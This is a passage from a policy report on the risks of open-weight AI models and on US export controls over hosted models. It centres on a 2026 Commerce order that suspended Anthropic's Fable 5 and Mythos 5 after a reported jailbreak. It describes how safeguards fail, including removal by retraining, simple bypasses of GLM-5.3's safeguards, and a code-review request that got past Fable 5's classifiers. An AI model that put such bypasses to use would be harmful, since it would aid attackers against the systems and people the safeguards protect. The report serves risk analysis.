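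They compared the retrained gpt-oss with OpenAI's closed model o3 and three open-weight models, DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking. In biology, it beat o3 by one point on a test of practical laboratory knowledge but did worse than o3 on the other internal tests. It was generally the strongest of the open models, though often by little. On outside tests by the non-profit SecureBio, it roughly matched o3 and scored about three to five points above DeepSeek's model. The laboratory-knowledge test may have been too easy to separate the best models. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management of Open-Weight Frontier Models* reports that leading open and closed models score within five points of human experts on it.

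The extra training hardly improved the model's hacking. It still scored below o3 on every test, and none of the models completed a simulated network attack without hints. Wallace and colleagues estimated that gpt-oss would need 367 attempts per challenge to solve 75% of the professional-level challenges. They concluded that publishing it would add only a small risk, which contributed to OpenAI's decision to publish.

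OpenAI retrained only its own model, so the comparison underestimated what attackers could get out of the other open models and made gpt-oss look more dangerous relative to them than it was. Other weaknesses of the study may have made gpt-oss look safer. The training sets were small and the tools simple, and a determined attacker might have done better. OpenAI also had an interest in the result, although SecureBio took part in some of the tests. The study is still much better evidence than a refusal rate, because it measured the altered model that an attacker would use.

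### Removing dangerous knowledge before training

OpenAI had also cut several biology datasets in gpt-oss's training data by about half, and found no clear effect on the model's knowledge of biology. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, removed far more. They trained several 6.9-billion-weight models from scratch on 550 billion tokens of text. Their strongest filter discarded every document containing at least two terms from a list of suspicious words, about 8% of the documents in the main training stage. In the final training stage, a milder version used a small language model to check the flagged documents and kept the harmless ones. Filtering took less than 1% of the computing power used for training.

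The researchers tested the models on multiple-choice questions about biology that could help someone make a weapon. Always choosing the longest of the four answers gave a score of 46% on the original test, so the researchers dropped questions that other models could answer from the choices alone.

They then attacked their own models by retraining them on 305 million tokens of relevant scientific text for up to 10,000 steps, which took about 17 hours on two powerful GPUs. The filtered models still did poorly on the dangerous questions and as well as unfiltered models on unrelated subjects. Safeguards added after training usually fail within a few hundred steps. Retraining on harmless encyclopaedia text undid the ones tested here, but it did not give the filtered models the knowledge they had never learned.

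Filtering does not stop a model from using information in its prompt. When the researchers put a summary of a relevant paper before the question, the filtered models answered well. A safeguard called circuit breaking, which scrambles the model's internal processing of harmful text, helped against this. But no combination of defences withstood retraining and supplied documents together. The models were much smaller than frontier models, and the test measured knowledge, not the ability to carry out laboratory work.

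Filtering training data probably works better against biological misuse than against hacking. A model can write good code without information about how biological viruses spread, but repairing a security flaw takes largely the same knowledge as exploiting it.

### How far open models trail closed ones

The effect of publishing a model's weights depends partly on how far open models lag behind closed ones. In 2024 the research group Epoch AI estimated the lag at 5 to 22 months, depending on the task, a figure cited by Özcan and colleagues. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a scientific review by a large international group of experts, put it at less than a year.

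More recent estimates of the lag are shorter. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* compares models on Epoch AI's index of hacking ability. The best open model, GLM-5.3, scores as well as the best closed models did six to seven months earlier. A Mozilla report puts China's open models four months behind American ones, according to *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind frontier US* in Tom's Hardware.

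These estimates are hard to compare because they use different tests. Each is also a single number, so it can't show where a model is stronger or weaker. By Z.ai's own figures, GLM-5.3 is slightly better than Claude Fable 5 at finding flaws, scoring 84.5 to 83.8 on the CyberGym test, but worse at turning them into working attacks. It has improved quickly at that second skill, scoring 54.4 on the ExploitBench test, compared with 24.4 for its predecessor.

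GLM-5.3 weakens the reassuring conclusions reached in 2024 about vulnerability detection. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), a study by Anthropic staff, reports that the model can build working attacks from start to finish without human help. Simple techniques got past its safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated tests, while the same techniques failed against Claude. Anthropic sells a competing closed model, but outside testers also found GLM-5.3 unusually capable. The security firm Irregular tested it on 13 simulated multi-stage attacks. It completed three at least once and failed the other ten every time. This was the strongest result Irregular had recorded for an openly available model, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026). Simulations do not show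 how often real attackers succeed.

For this threat, comparing GLM-5.3's test scores with those of the best closed model is misleading, because safeguards may prevent attackers from using the closed model. If Claude's safeguards hold, GLM-5.3 adds much more to what attackers can do than the scores suggest.

The gap also gives defenders time. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which it describes as the first model able to build sophisticated attacks on its own. It limited access to selected defenders, who used the model to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. Z.ai published GLM-5.3's weights in August. A lag of a few months can reduce the harm from a later publication, but only if people repair the flaws in time.

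### Small increases and a moving baseline

A limit on marginal risk has a serious weakness if each new model is compared only with the one before it. In an invented example, a regulator allows any publication that raises the yearly probability of a certain disaster by less than one percentage point. Ten developers in turn publish models that each add 0.8 points. Every model passes, yet the probability has risen by 8 points. If *R₀* is the risk at the start and *Rₙ* the risk after *n* publications, then

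*(R₁ − R₀) + (R₂ − R₁) + … + (Rₙ − Rₙ₋₁) = Rₙ − R₀*

A limit on each bracket does not set a fixed limit on the total. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge this and advise developers to consider absolute risk too. Tse and colleagues recommend regular reviews of the cumulative trend. A regulator could also compare every model with a baseline from the same fixed date, or set a ceiling that no published model may exceed.

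The baseline also depends on what other developers do. Suppose that two companies plan to publish equally dangerous models on the same day. If only one holds back, the public still gets the other's model, so each publication has a counterfactual impact of zero. Each company can truthfully claim that its own decision makes no difference, even though the danger would not arise if both held back.

The same problem arises between countries. All three open-weight models in OpenAI's comparison were Chinese. A government could turn that comparison into a rule that lets American developers publish any model no more dangerous than the best Chinese open model. The rule has some logic, because keeping an American model private does little to stop an attacker who can download an equally capable Chinese one.

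But such a rule would let Chinese developers set the American limit, which would rise whenever they published a more dangerous model. If China set its limit by American models in the same way, each country could cite the other's last publication to justify its next one, and small differences in measurement would let both limits gradually rise.

The comparison would also need to cover both models after malicious retraining, but OpenAI did not retrain the Chinese models this way. Test scores may miss other differences, such as how much a model costs to run or how easily people can retrain it. A reference line is therefore useful evidence about the effect of publishing one model, but a poor substitute for deciding how much total risk is acceptable.

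### Monitoring, tiers and the case for openness

*Restrict the Availability of Model Weights For Dual-Use Foundation Models*, a chapter of NTIA's 2024 report, compares three policies: restricting publication, monitoring the risks, and accepting or promoting openness. NTIA recommended monitoring, under which the government would collect evidence and build the expertise to act but would not restrict open weights for the time being.

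NTIA accepted that restrictions might keep dangerous tools from criminals and hostile states, but restrictions could also slow safety research and drive investment and talent abroad. If other countries kept publishing, the risks would remain whatever the United States did. Monitoring also has drawbacks, because the government needs specialists in many fields and companies have to hand over information.

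GLM-5.3 shows both the value and the limits of this approach. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation assessed the model's hacking abilities and published its findings on 17 September 2026, which is the kind of work NTIA had in mind. But by then the weights had been public for almost three weeks. An American ban on publication would not have helped either, because the developer was Chinese.

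Özcan and colleagues want developers to provide evidence of safety before they publish weights. They argue that the lack of a catastrophe so far is not evidence that open models are safe, and that by the time evidence of harm appears, nobody will be able to withdraw the model responsible. They differ from NTIA mainly on this burden of proof, because NTIA would wait for evidence of danger before it restricted publication.

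Tse and colleagues propose three tiers based on a similar idea. A developer may publish a "green" model because the remaining risk is acceptable even after malicious retraining. The developer should restrict access to a "yellow" model or release it in stages, and should suspend the release of a "red" one. They recommend stricter capability limits for open models than for hosted ones, since a developer cannot rely on safeguards that users can remove.

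Z.ai co-wrote this framework, which presents the company's handling of GLM-5.3 as a good example of staged release. The delay allowed two more weeks of safety tests, but Anthropic's researchers could still easily get around the published model's safeguards. The value of a staged release therefore depends on the final decision whether to publish, and a developer that makes this decision alone has a commercial reason to go ahead.

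The case for publication rests on several benefits that a study of misuse leaves out:

- **Research.** Scientists can examine and alter a model's internal workings, and repeat an experiment years later on exactly the same model. Closed providers often retire old versions. Some research also needs the training data, which developers of open models rarely publish.
- **Privacy.** Users can keep confidential records on their own machines.
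- **Competition.** A small company can build on a published model without paying for its training. Kapoor and colleagues put the cost of training Meta's Llama 2 models at around $6 million at early 2024 prices, and frontier models cost far more. Open weights do little about the concentrated market for chips, however.
- **Power.** If only a few companies control the best models, those companies decide what everyone else may use them for. Published weights let other people make different choices, including harmful ones.

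Competition between countries is now part of this debate. In a joint report on Chinese models, the House Committee on Homeland Security (2026) found that the United States had no open-weight alternative that could compete on price and performance, and recommended building one. This is a reason to publish some good American models, but not a reason to publish every model, however dangerous.

### What the law allows

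American export law mostly does not restrict published weights, because section 734.7 of the EAR excludes published material. Posting a file on a public website counts as publication. The short-lived AI Diffusion Rule of 2025 also exempted open weights. So even if a developer needed a licence to export private weights, it could post the same file publicly without one. There is some logic to this, because export controls separate permitted recipients from forbidden ones, and publication makes the file available to both.

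A gated download for approved researchers would probably not qualify for the exclusion. A licence that forbids some users from passing on the model could also make it unclear whether the exclusion applies. BIS could narrow the exclusion by changing its rules, but a ban on publishing weights would face a free-speech challenge.

That challenge comes from the encryption disputes of the 1990s, when the United States controlled strong encryption software as a weapon. Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student at Berkeley, wanted to publish an encryption program, and the State Department told him he needed a licence. In *Bernstein v. United States* (1999), two of three appeals judges held that the program's source code was protected expression and that the licence requirement was an unlawful prior restraint, a rule that makes people get the government's approval before they speak. The court later withdrew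 that decision so that it could rehear the case, but the government relaxed its rules and the rehearing never took place. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), another appeals court also held that the First Amendment protects source code, but did not decide whether the export rules were lawful.

Several organisations told NTIA that the same protection should cover weights. One of them, the Abundance Institute, compared weights to object code, the form of a program that a computer runs. This comparison may not help its case, because the judges in *Bernstein* relied on programmers' use of source code to communicate with each other, and nobody reads a trillion weights that way. NTIA also cites the legal scholar Alan Rozenshtein, who denies that there is a general First Amendment right to distribute weights. The encryption cases do not settle the matter, and the government can narrowly restrict even protected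 speech if the danger is serious enough.

The EU's AI Act gives open models a limited exemption. Developers of general-purpose models normally have to prepare technical documentation for regulators and for companies that build on their models. Developers who publish the weights, the architecture and information on use under a free and open licence are exempt from this requirement, but they must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data.

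The exemption does not cover models that pose "systemic risk", which the Act presumes if training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. Developers of such models must evaluate them, test them against attacks and report serious incidents, whether the weights are open or closed. The European Commission's guidelines also exclude licences that require some commercial users to make a separate agreement, so Kimi K3's licence would probably not qualify. The exemption therefore helps developers of smaller models much more than developers at the frontier. Tse and colleagues note that someone who modifies a published model can also become its legal provider if the change significantly affects its generality, capabilities or systemic risk.

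### Controls before and after publication

Most effective controls come before publication. Filtering training data is probably the most durable technical measure, at least for specialised knowledge that a model can do without. Safeguards added after training are much weaker. Some methods try to make a finished model forget dangerous knowledge, but Tse and colleagues report that retraining on as few as ten unrelated examples has undone leading versions of them. Separate programs that screen questions and answers can prevent accidents, but anyone with the weights can leave them out.

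A developer should therefore test the model after trying to remove its safeguards, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss. If the modified model is too dangerous, the developer can offer a hosted version, give approved researchers access or keep the model private. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) calls the effectiveness of open-model safeguards unclear. This uncertainty is a reason for caution with the most capable models, because the developer cannot take back published weights.

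After publication, the developer has to rely on other people to limit misuse. Websites that distribute models can remove versions made for abuse, and companies that host models can check customers and close accounts. These measures make misuse less convenient, especially with models too large for most people to run at home, but they do not affect copies on private machines. Hidden marks in the weights or in generated text may help investigators trace a model, although a skilled user can often remove them. The developer can also release a safer version, but users do not have to install it.

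The remaining controls protect the likely targets, whatever model an attacker uses. Software companies can use the same open models to find and fix flaws in their products, and firms that make DNA to order can check each order for dangerous sequences.

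## Foreign use of models hosted in the United States

Someone in another country who uses a model hosted in the United States receives its answers but not its weights, and the provider can still monitor, limit or withdraw the service. In June 2026, Anthropic withdrew two models from all its customers within hours, then restored one of them for everyone less than three weeks later.

Two arrangements are harder to classify. Some providers let customers train a hosted model further on their own data, but the adapted weights stay on the provider's servers, so this is still hosted access. An American developer may copy its weights to a data centre in Frankfurt to serve German customers faster. Those customers still receive only answers, but the weights have left the United States, and the developer must protect them from theft in one more place.

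### Who the foreign users are

Export law defines a foreign person by legal status rather than location. The term covers, roughly, anyone who is neither a US citizen nor a lawful permanent resident, and any company incorporated abroad. It therefore includes a French engineer in San Francisco on a temporary work visa but not an American student in Paris.

Most foreign users are ordinary customers, such as programmers, hospitals and government agencies. There is no obvious reason to expect more misuse from them than from American customers.

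American companies, including AI developers, employ foreign staff in the United States. Many use a model through the same chat window as everyone else. A few work directly with the weights and training code, which gives them access that no customer has.

Criminals want help with break-ins and fraud. They may live anywhere, including the United States, so their nationality is a poor guide to the danger they pose. Some steal a real customer's credentials instead of opening their own accounts.

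Firms tied to rival states may want a hosted model's answers for military or intelligence work, or to train a competing model. They have money and time, and can set up companies in other countries. Their requests may also look like those of any other large business, so the firms are hard to catch by reading requests one at a time.

Resellers buy access to models and pass it on, sometimes to people the provider has barred. Many companies openly do something similar. For example, a firm that sells software to lawyers may send all its customers' questions to a model through one account. The provider sees a single customer in both cases, but the honest firm will say who its users are if the provider asks.

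### What providers can do

An ordinary sign-up gives the provider an email address, a payment card and an internet address, none of which reveals citizenship. The provider may know a business customer well and know nothing about its employees. To keep out particular people, it could ask everyone for a passport, but it would lose honest customers and have to guard a large store of sensitive documents, and criminals would still use borrowed or stolen identities. Even a passport may not settle the matter. In 2008 guidance, the Bureau of Industry and Security explained that it decides unclear cases by looking at a person's family, professional, financial and employment ties, which no provider can examine at login.

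A provider can refuse connections and payment cards from certain countries at little cost, but a virtual private network can make a request from Shanghai appear to come from Los Angeles, and a Chinese company can open an office in Singapore. In September 2025, Anthropic addressed the second problem by barring companies that are more than 50% owned, directly or indirectly, by companies headquartered in regions it does not serve, such as China, wherever the subsidiary operates. This rule covers the Singapore office, which a location check would miss. It is harder to apply when a Chinese investor holds 40% of a firm and has a private agreement to choose its managers. The rule also excludes firms that pose no danger, and it does nothing to stop criminals.

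Filters screen requests rather than users. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes the filters on Claude Fable 5. Small AI systems called classifiers check the conversation as it happens and block anything that looks like a harmful hacking task. Anthropic set them to also block some requests that are probably harmless, which it calls a safety margin. A way around the classifiers is called a "jailbreak". A minor jailbreak only unlocks requests in the safety margin, a narrow harmful one unlocks a specific dangerous ability, and a universal one unlocks a whole class of dangerous abilities.

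Such filters mainly burden honest users. Suppose that 100 out of a million security-related requests are malicious, and that a filter catches 99% of those but blocks 5% of the rest. It would stop 99 malicious requests and about 50,000 harmless ones, so only about one blocked request in 500 would be malicious. The provider could block fewer harmless requests by loosening the filter, but would then miss more attacks.

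Monitoring can pick up what a filter misses. A single request to check code for flaws means little, but an account that sends thousands of such requests at all hours from many internet addresses may belong to a reseller or a criminal group. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company keeps Fable 5 customers' data for 30 days to study jailbreaks, a policy it admits "carries real costs" with customers. But monitoring often works only after the first harm, and patient attackers can divide a job among many accounts.

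A trusted-access programme gives vetted users more access than the public gets. Claude Mythos 5 is the same underlying model as Fable 5 but has fewer safeguards, and Anthropic offered it only to a small number of partners for defensive security work. Vetting users in advance partly solves the problem that defenders and attackers make similar requests. But small companies and foreign agencies may find it hard to get approved, and anyone who steals a partner's credentials gets the less restricted model.

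Filters and monitoring are the only controls that apply to both American and foreign criminals. Regional and ownership rules work better against rival firms, whose individual requests may be harmless. No provider can reliably separate foreign from American users at a few hours' notice, as the US government demanded in June 2026.

### Remote use in export law before 2026

For years American export law treated remote use of a computer program as a service, not an export. The main authorities are three advisory opinions in which BIS answered companies' questions about cloud computing.

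In the first, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2009) considered companies that rent out computing power over the internet. It concluded that the service was not subject to the EAR because the provider did not ship or transmit any goods, software or technology to the user. The provider therefore did not have to ask about customers' nationality. If a customer abroad retrieved the results of a calculation, the provider was not the exporter.

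BIS added the qualification that a provider may be exporting technology if it sends customers non-public manuals or technical help. A provider also needs a licence if it knows that its service will directly assist work on chemical or biological weapons anywhere, or on missiles in certain countries. "Knowledge" here includes awareness of a high probability of such assistance, so a provider cannot ignore strong evidence of it.

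The second opinion, dated 11 January 2011 in the *Advisory Opinions* of the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), dealt with the provider's foreign employees, since network administrators might see controlled data that a customer had stored on the provider's machines. BIS decided that the provider did not need a deemed-export licence for them because it was not the exporter of the customer's data. This left the customer's responsibility unclear. The export lawyer Burns (2011) pointed out that the same worry applied to the whole internet, because foreign administrators run many of the servers that carry data.

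The third opinion, the Bureau of Industry and Security's (BIS) *Advisory Opinion on Cloud-based Storefronts* (2014), covers the situation closest to a hosted AI model. Customers used a provider's programs on its servers without downloading them. BIS again found no export of software, even when the customer was a foreign government and the program contained encryption that would have needed a licence if sent abroad. But it added that "there may be export of technology in this context", and did not explain when.

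The customers in BIS's 2009 opinion brought their own data and ran programs whose work the provider could not see. An AI model's answer, by contrast, is new text that the provider's own system generates, and it might contain technical information that the EAR control. BIS also warned in 2009 that different facts could lead to a different result. The opinions are therefore good evidence that remote use is not an export of the model, but they do not rule out that an answer could be an export.

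The deemed-export rule treats a release (in the export-law sense) to a foreign person inside the United States as an export to that person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residence. When BIS explained a 2016 rule, it said that a brief look at an item is not necessarily a release and that potential access alone is not one, according to Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*

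Sanctions law is stricter about services than export control law. Export Law Blog's *Some Clouds Do Have Silver Linings (or Not)* gives the example of a cloud provider with a user in Iran. In BIS's view, the provider may not have exported any software, but it has still broken the Treasury's sanctions rules by supplying a service. The government could therefore already block access to hosted models for some countries and people without treating that access as a software export.

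### The order of 12 June 2026

On 2 June 2026 the White House issued an executive order on AI and security that created a voluntary programme for testing models before launch. According to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, developers of certain advanced models could give the government up to 30 days to check them, mainly for hacking abilities. The order expressly ruled out mandatory licensing. By late June the government had not published the procedures or defined which models the programme covered.

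Anthropic launched Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. On 12 June it received a letter from the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, requiring it to get a licence before giving any foreign national, including its own foreign employees, access to either model anywhere in the world. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties but did not explain why the restrictions were necessary, according to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a reprint of Bloomberg's report.

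The document was an "is informed" letter, which BIS can use to tell an individual company privately that it needs a licence for something the public rules allow. BIS has often sent such letters to makers of chips and chip-making equipment about particular customers in China. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* notes that the method was familiar but the order's breadth was unprecedented.

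Lutnick relied on two provisions, as the law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains. A section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 allows interim controls on new technologies essential to national security. Section 744.22(b) of the EAR lets BIS require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach the military intelligence services of certain countries, including China and Russia, or serve their purposes.

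The second provision concerns particular countries, but the order covered every foreigner, including Canadians and Britons. The first provision leaves a question about procedure. Four House members from both parties wrote to Lutnick on 18 June in the Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations to the “Claude Mythos 5”* (2026). They asked whether the department had held the consultation and given the public notice that the Act requires for such controls, and whether it had tested other models against the same standard.

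Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone that evening. Its other models stayed available.

### Two accounts of the jailbreak

The order came after researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, reported a way around some of Fable 5's safeguards. The government and Anthropic gave very different accounts of how serious this was.

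The government's side comes mostly from David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, who is quoted in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026). Sacks said the jailbreak enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon". By this account, officials asked Anthropic to fix the weakness or withdraw the model, Anthropic refused, and the export order was a last resort.

Anthropic replied on the night of the order that the technique amounted to asking the model to read a body of code and fix its flaws. The company had seen it find a few minor, known vulnerabilities. Nobody had found a universal jailbreak after thousands of hours of testing. Anthropic objected that if narrow jailbreaks justified a recall, no frontier developer could launch a model, since every safeguard in the industry has such weaknesses.

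In a more detailed statement on 30 June, Anthropic disclosed that in one case Fable 5 had also written code showing how to exploit a vulnerability. But every other model that Anthropic tested could write the same code, including its own small model Claude Haiku 4.5, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.7. Several weaker models could also find the same vulnerabilities.

If those tests are right, what the researchers got out of Fable 5 would have given an attacker almost nothing that another model could not. But a government would also want to know what else the technique could unlock, and five harmless examples do not rule out dangerous ones. Anthropic reported that the technique exposed none of the abilities that set Mythos apart, but the company had an obvious interest in that finding, and neither the Amazon report nor the government's assessment is public.

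Part of the difficulty is that there is no agreed measure of how bad a jailbreak is. Anthropic proposed scoring each one on four questions:

- how far it takes the user beyond what existing tools can do
- how many different harmful tasks it works for
- how little effort it takes to turn the result into an attack
- how easily other people can find the technique

On Anthropic's account, the Amazon technique would score low on the first two questions. It might score higher on the last two, because a request to read code and fix it takes little skill to write or to think of. The first question, which is essentially about counterfactual impact, probably deserves the most weight, because a technique that is easy to copy does little harm if it gives people nothing new.

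### How the order ended

The government relaxed the order in two steps. On 26 June Lutnick wrote to Anthropic that he had found "appropriate safeguards" for certain trusted partners to use Mythos 5, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies*. The companies and agencies on an attached list, and their foreign employees, no longer needed a licence. Reddie (2026) adds in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos But Major Questions Remain* that the exemption also covered Anthropic's foreign staff. Fable 5, the version with the stronger safeguards, stayed under the full restriction for four more days.

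On 30 June the department lifted the controls on both models, and Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July. Lutnick wrote on X that the government had worked with Anthropic to ensure the model's "alignment" with American interests, as Fortune (2026) reports. A group of American organisations regained access to Mythos 5, while Anthropic and the government continued to discuss access for other partners.

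Anthropic had meanwhile trained a new classifier with the government's help. It blocks the Amazon technique in more than 99% of cases and passes blocked requests to a weaker model, but it interrupts ordinary programming work more often. The company promised the government earlier access to important new models and their safeguards, quick reports of serious jailbreaks, and staff and computing power for joint research. The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* presents the lifting of the controls as a result of these security commitments.

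The quick repair suggests that the weakness did not require a long worldwide shutdown, if it required one at all. It also suggests that Anthropic could have done more about the technique before the order, if officials really had asked it to.

One of Anthropic's customers sued over the order, though Anthropic itself did not. Legion LegalTech, a San Jose company that makes software for lawyers, filed *Legion LegalTech, Corp. v. United States* in the federal court in Washington on 23 June. Some of its developers are Canadians who work from Canada. *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (The Next Web, 2026) reports that Legion called the harm "existential" and asked the court to set the order aside. Legion argued, among other things, that the government had exceeded its powers under the Export Control Reform Act (*Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to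 undo Fable 5, Mythos 5*, MLex, 2026).

As of early December 2026, there was no public report of a ruling or a dismissal. The order was withdrawn a week after the filing, which gave Legion most of what it wanted and may have made the case moot, since courts do not usually rule on an order that no longer applies. Legion could reply that the government may issue such an order again. Whether Commerce had the power to issue the order will remain unsettled until a court decides such a case.

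### Four things the order might have controlled

The legal answer depends on what Commerce was controlling. Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, distinguishes between the weights, the dangerous content the model can produce, and any access to the running model. Access by foreign employees needs separate treatment because it can involve either the weights or ordinary use of the model.

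| Object of control | Whom a licence rule would reach | Would it keep attackers from using the jailbreak? |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | Foreign staff and partners who handle the file | No, because attackers do not need the file |
| Dangerous answers | Foreign users who ask for them | Yes, for foreign attackers, if the filters work |
| Any use of the model | Every foreign user, and everyone else if the provider cannot tell them apart | Yes, for foreign attackers, while the ban lasts |
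| Access by foreign employees | Foreign staff of the developer and its customers | No, unless an employee is the attacker |

Weights are the easiest of these to fit into export law. Rozenshtein considers them the actual technology, and the *Harvard Law Review* essay accepts that giving an employee access to them is probably a release. But the EAR had no specific entry for weights in June 2026, because the Trump administration had abandoned the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have created one. A rule about weights would not have affected Fable 5's customers, who never receive them.

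Dangerous answers from a model are closer to what worried the government. The EAR's definition of technology covers information needed to develop or use a controlled item, and Rozenshtein thinks this arguably includes some model outputs, such as instructions for a cyberattack. Joe Khawam and Tim Schnabel argue in Just Security that today's frontier models can probably generate information that export law already controls. They consider this a separate problem from the security of the weights.

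This theory avoids the question of whether using a model reveals the model, because the user plainly receives the answer. But it supports a narrower order than the one Lutnick sent. He restricted the models as a whole, including their use for poetry and tax advice, and did not identify any controlled item that the answers would help someone build or use. The *Harvard Law Review* essay adds that an answer the model has not yet written is at most potential access, which BIS does not count as a release. A licence rule for certain kinds of answer, enforced by filters, would have fitted the theory better.

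Lutnick's order covered any use of the models, and this has the weakest legal basis. The three advisory opinions weigh against it. In January 2026 the House of Representatives had also passed a bill, the Remote Access Security Act, to give BIS power over remote access, which suggests its members did not think BIS already had that power.

The government might argue that use gives away the model indirectly, because a rival can train its own model on the answers. The *Harvard Law Review* essay compares this to ordinary software. The deemed-export rule covers source code but expressly excludes object code, the form that a computer runs, even though a skilled engineer can laboriously reconstruct much of the source code from it. The essay reasons that if this possibility does not make sharing object code a release, the possibility of training a rival model should not make a chat with Fable 5 a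 release either.

The comparison is persuasive for foreign people inside the United States, but it covers only half of the order. The exclusion of object code is part of the deemed-export rule. Sending object code to another country, such as by shipping controlled software on a disk, can still be an export. For users abroad, the better argument, from the 2014 opinion, is that the provider sends them no software in any form.

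A foreign employee who works with the weights may well receive controlled technology if the weights are controlled, while one who only types questions receives no more than a customer does. The order treated both the same way. Rozenshtein warned that restricting foreign researchers who work with the weights could keep out some of the people needed to repair the weakness, and could make it hard for American developers to hire foreign talent over the long term. The government seems to have accepted at least part of this, because it exempted Anthropic's foreign staff for Mythos 5 before it lifted the rest of the order.

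### The case for the order

The best defence of the order is that, if officials believed a jailbreak could give foreigners a serious hacking tool, the cautious course was to stop access first and argue about the technical details afterwards. A wrongly suspended model can come back in a few weeks, as Fable 5 did, but an attack on a hospital or a power grid cannot be undone. Loveless, writing as an export lawyer in *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension*, says that export controls have always covered intangible technology and software.

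Anthropic had also helped to make this case by describing the abilities of its Mythos models as too dangerous for general release. Only safeguards kept the public from using those abilities in Fable 5. *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models after U.S. government bars it* (Kahn, 2026) quotes the security researcher Peter Girnus, who joked that if a company calls its product a munition, a government will eventually believe it. Mayer Brown is sceptical about other parts of the order but agrees that the models' reported abilities gave BIS a factual basis for worrying about foreign military intelligence.

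The worldwide scope has some justification, because a ban on Chinese and Russian users alone would have been easy to evade through a virtual private network, a reseller or a subsidiary in a third country. The government might also win in court even with a strained reading of the law. Forecast International's *Echoes of Export Control Past* (2026) cautions that judges give the government considerable leeway on national security.

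These arguments justify a short suspension of Fable 5 better than they justify a ban on foreigners. The danger came from a weakness in the safeguards that an American criminal could exploit as easily as a foreign one. The order applied only to foreigners, so if Anthropic had been able to check nationality, Americans would have kept access to Fable 5 with the weakness still in it.

The government also did not restrict similar models. If Anthropic was right that GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7 could do the same work, an attacker who lost Fable 5 could have switched to one of them. The Cato Institute argued that if the administration thought such restrictions lawful and necessary, it should have applied them to many more models. Some commentators suspected that the aim was to punish Anthropic, which had quarrelled with the Pentagon since February over military uses of its models. The timing fits that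 explanation, as does the fact that only one company was singled out. But OpenAI limited the launch of GPT-5.6 on 26 June to a small group of partners at the government's request, so officials were not worried only about the hacking abilities of Anthropic's models.

A better legal route was probably available. Mayer Brown suggests that BIS could define the technical abilities it is worried about and publish a control on them in its category for new technologies, so that every developer would know the standard. Sanctions law can cover online services directly, but it works best against named countries and people. Congress has also barred its use against "informational materials", which might include a model's answers. Both routes are slower than a private letter. The R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco* objects that the letter amounted to the compulsory approval that the White House had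 ruled out ten days earlier, and that it involved even less process than the voluntary programme.

### Whom the order reached

The order targeted foreign attackers, particularly the military intelligence services of a few countries. Nobody has shown publicly that any of them had used Fable 5. No one had stolen or published the weights, so measures against theft or publication would not have helped. The threat was misuse of a hosted model, and a better filter ended the dispute.

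Most of those who lost access were ordinary Anthropic customers. They included Legion's developers in Canada and the UK's AI Security Institute, which had been testing the two models for dangers. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that the loss also weakened the cyber capabilities of American allies. American customers lost access too, although the order did not mention them.

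Business customers would have faced trouble even if Anthropic had been able to keep serving Americans. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* points out that many companies build a model into internal tools and automated systems that send it requests without anyone typing them. A company with one foreign contractor might have had to find every such tool and work out who could use it, directly or indirectly.

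Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer notes that Anthropic has since changed its privacy policy so that it may collect data on users' citizenship and nationality. If it collects this data, it could apply a future order of this kind to foreigners without affecting American customers, but nationality would still be a poor indicator of who is planning an attack.

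## Distillation: training a rival model on another model's answers

In distillation, developers train one model, the student, on the answers of another, the teacher. They often use the technique on their own large models to make smaller ones that are cheaper to run. The dispute is over developers who distil a competitor's model against its owner's wishes, often through accounts under false names. American officials and companies tend to call this theft, although the teacher's weights never leave the owner's server.

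### How a student learns from a teacher

A language model gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. Let *p(v | x)* be the teacher's probability for token *v* after the text *x*, and *q(v | x)* the student's. Classical distillation adjusts the student's weights to make the following quantity, the loss, as small as possible on average over many texts:

*loss = − Σ p(v | x) log q(v | x)*, summed over every token *v*

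The loss is smallest when the student's probabilities equal the teacher's. Suppose that after "The capital of Australia is", the teacher gives Canberra 90%, Sydney 8% and Melbourne 2%, while a half-trained student gives them 50%, 30% and 20%. The student's loss is 0.75, using natural logarithms, and would fall to its minimum of 0.38 if the student matched the teacher. So a single query can teach the student both the right answer and the probability the teacher gives each wrong one.

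An API usually returns only text. The teacher picks one token at random according to its probabilities, and the customer receives "Canberra" without any percentages. The student then learns to maximise the likelihood of the text that the teacher produced. For an answer made up of the tokens *y₁, y₂* and so on, the loss is:

*loss = − Σ log q(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁)*, summed over every position *t*

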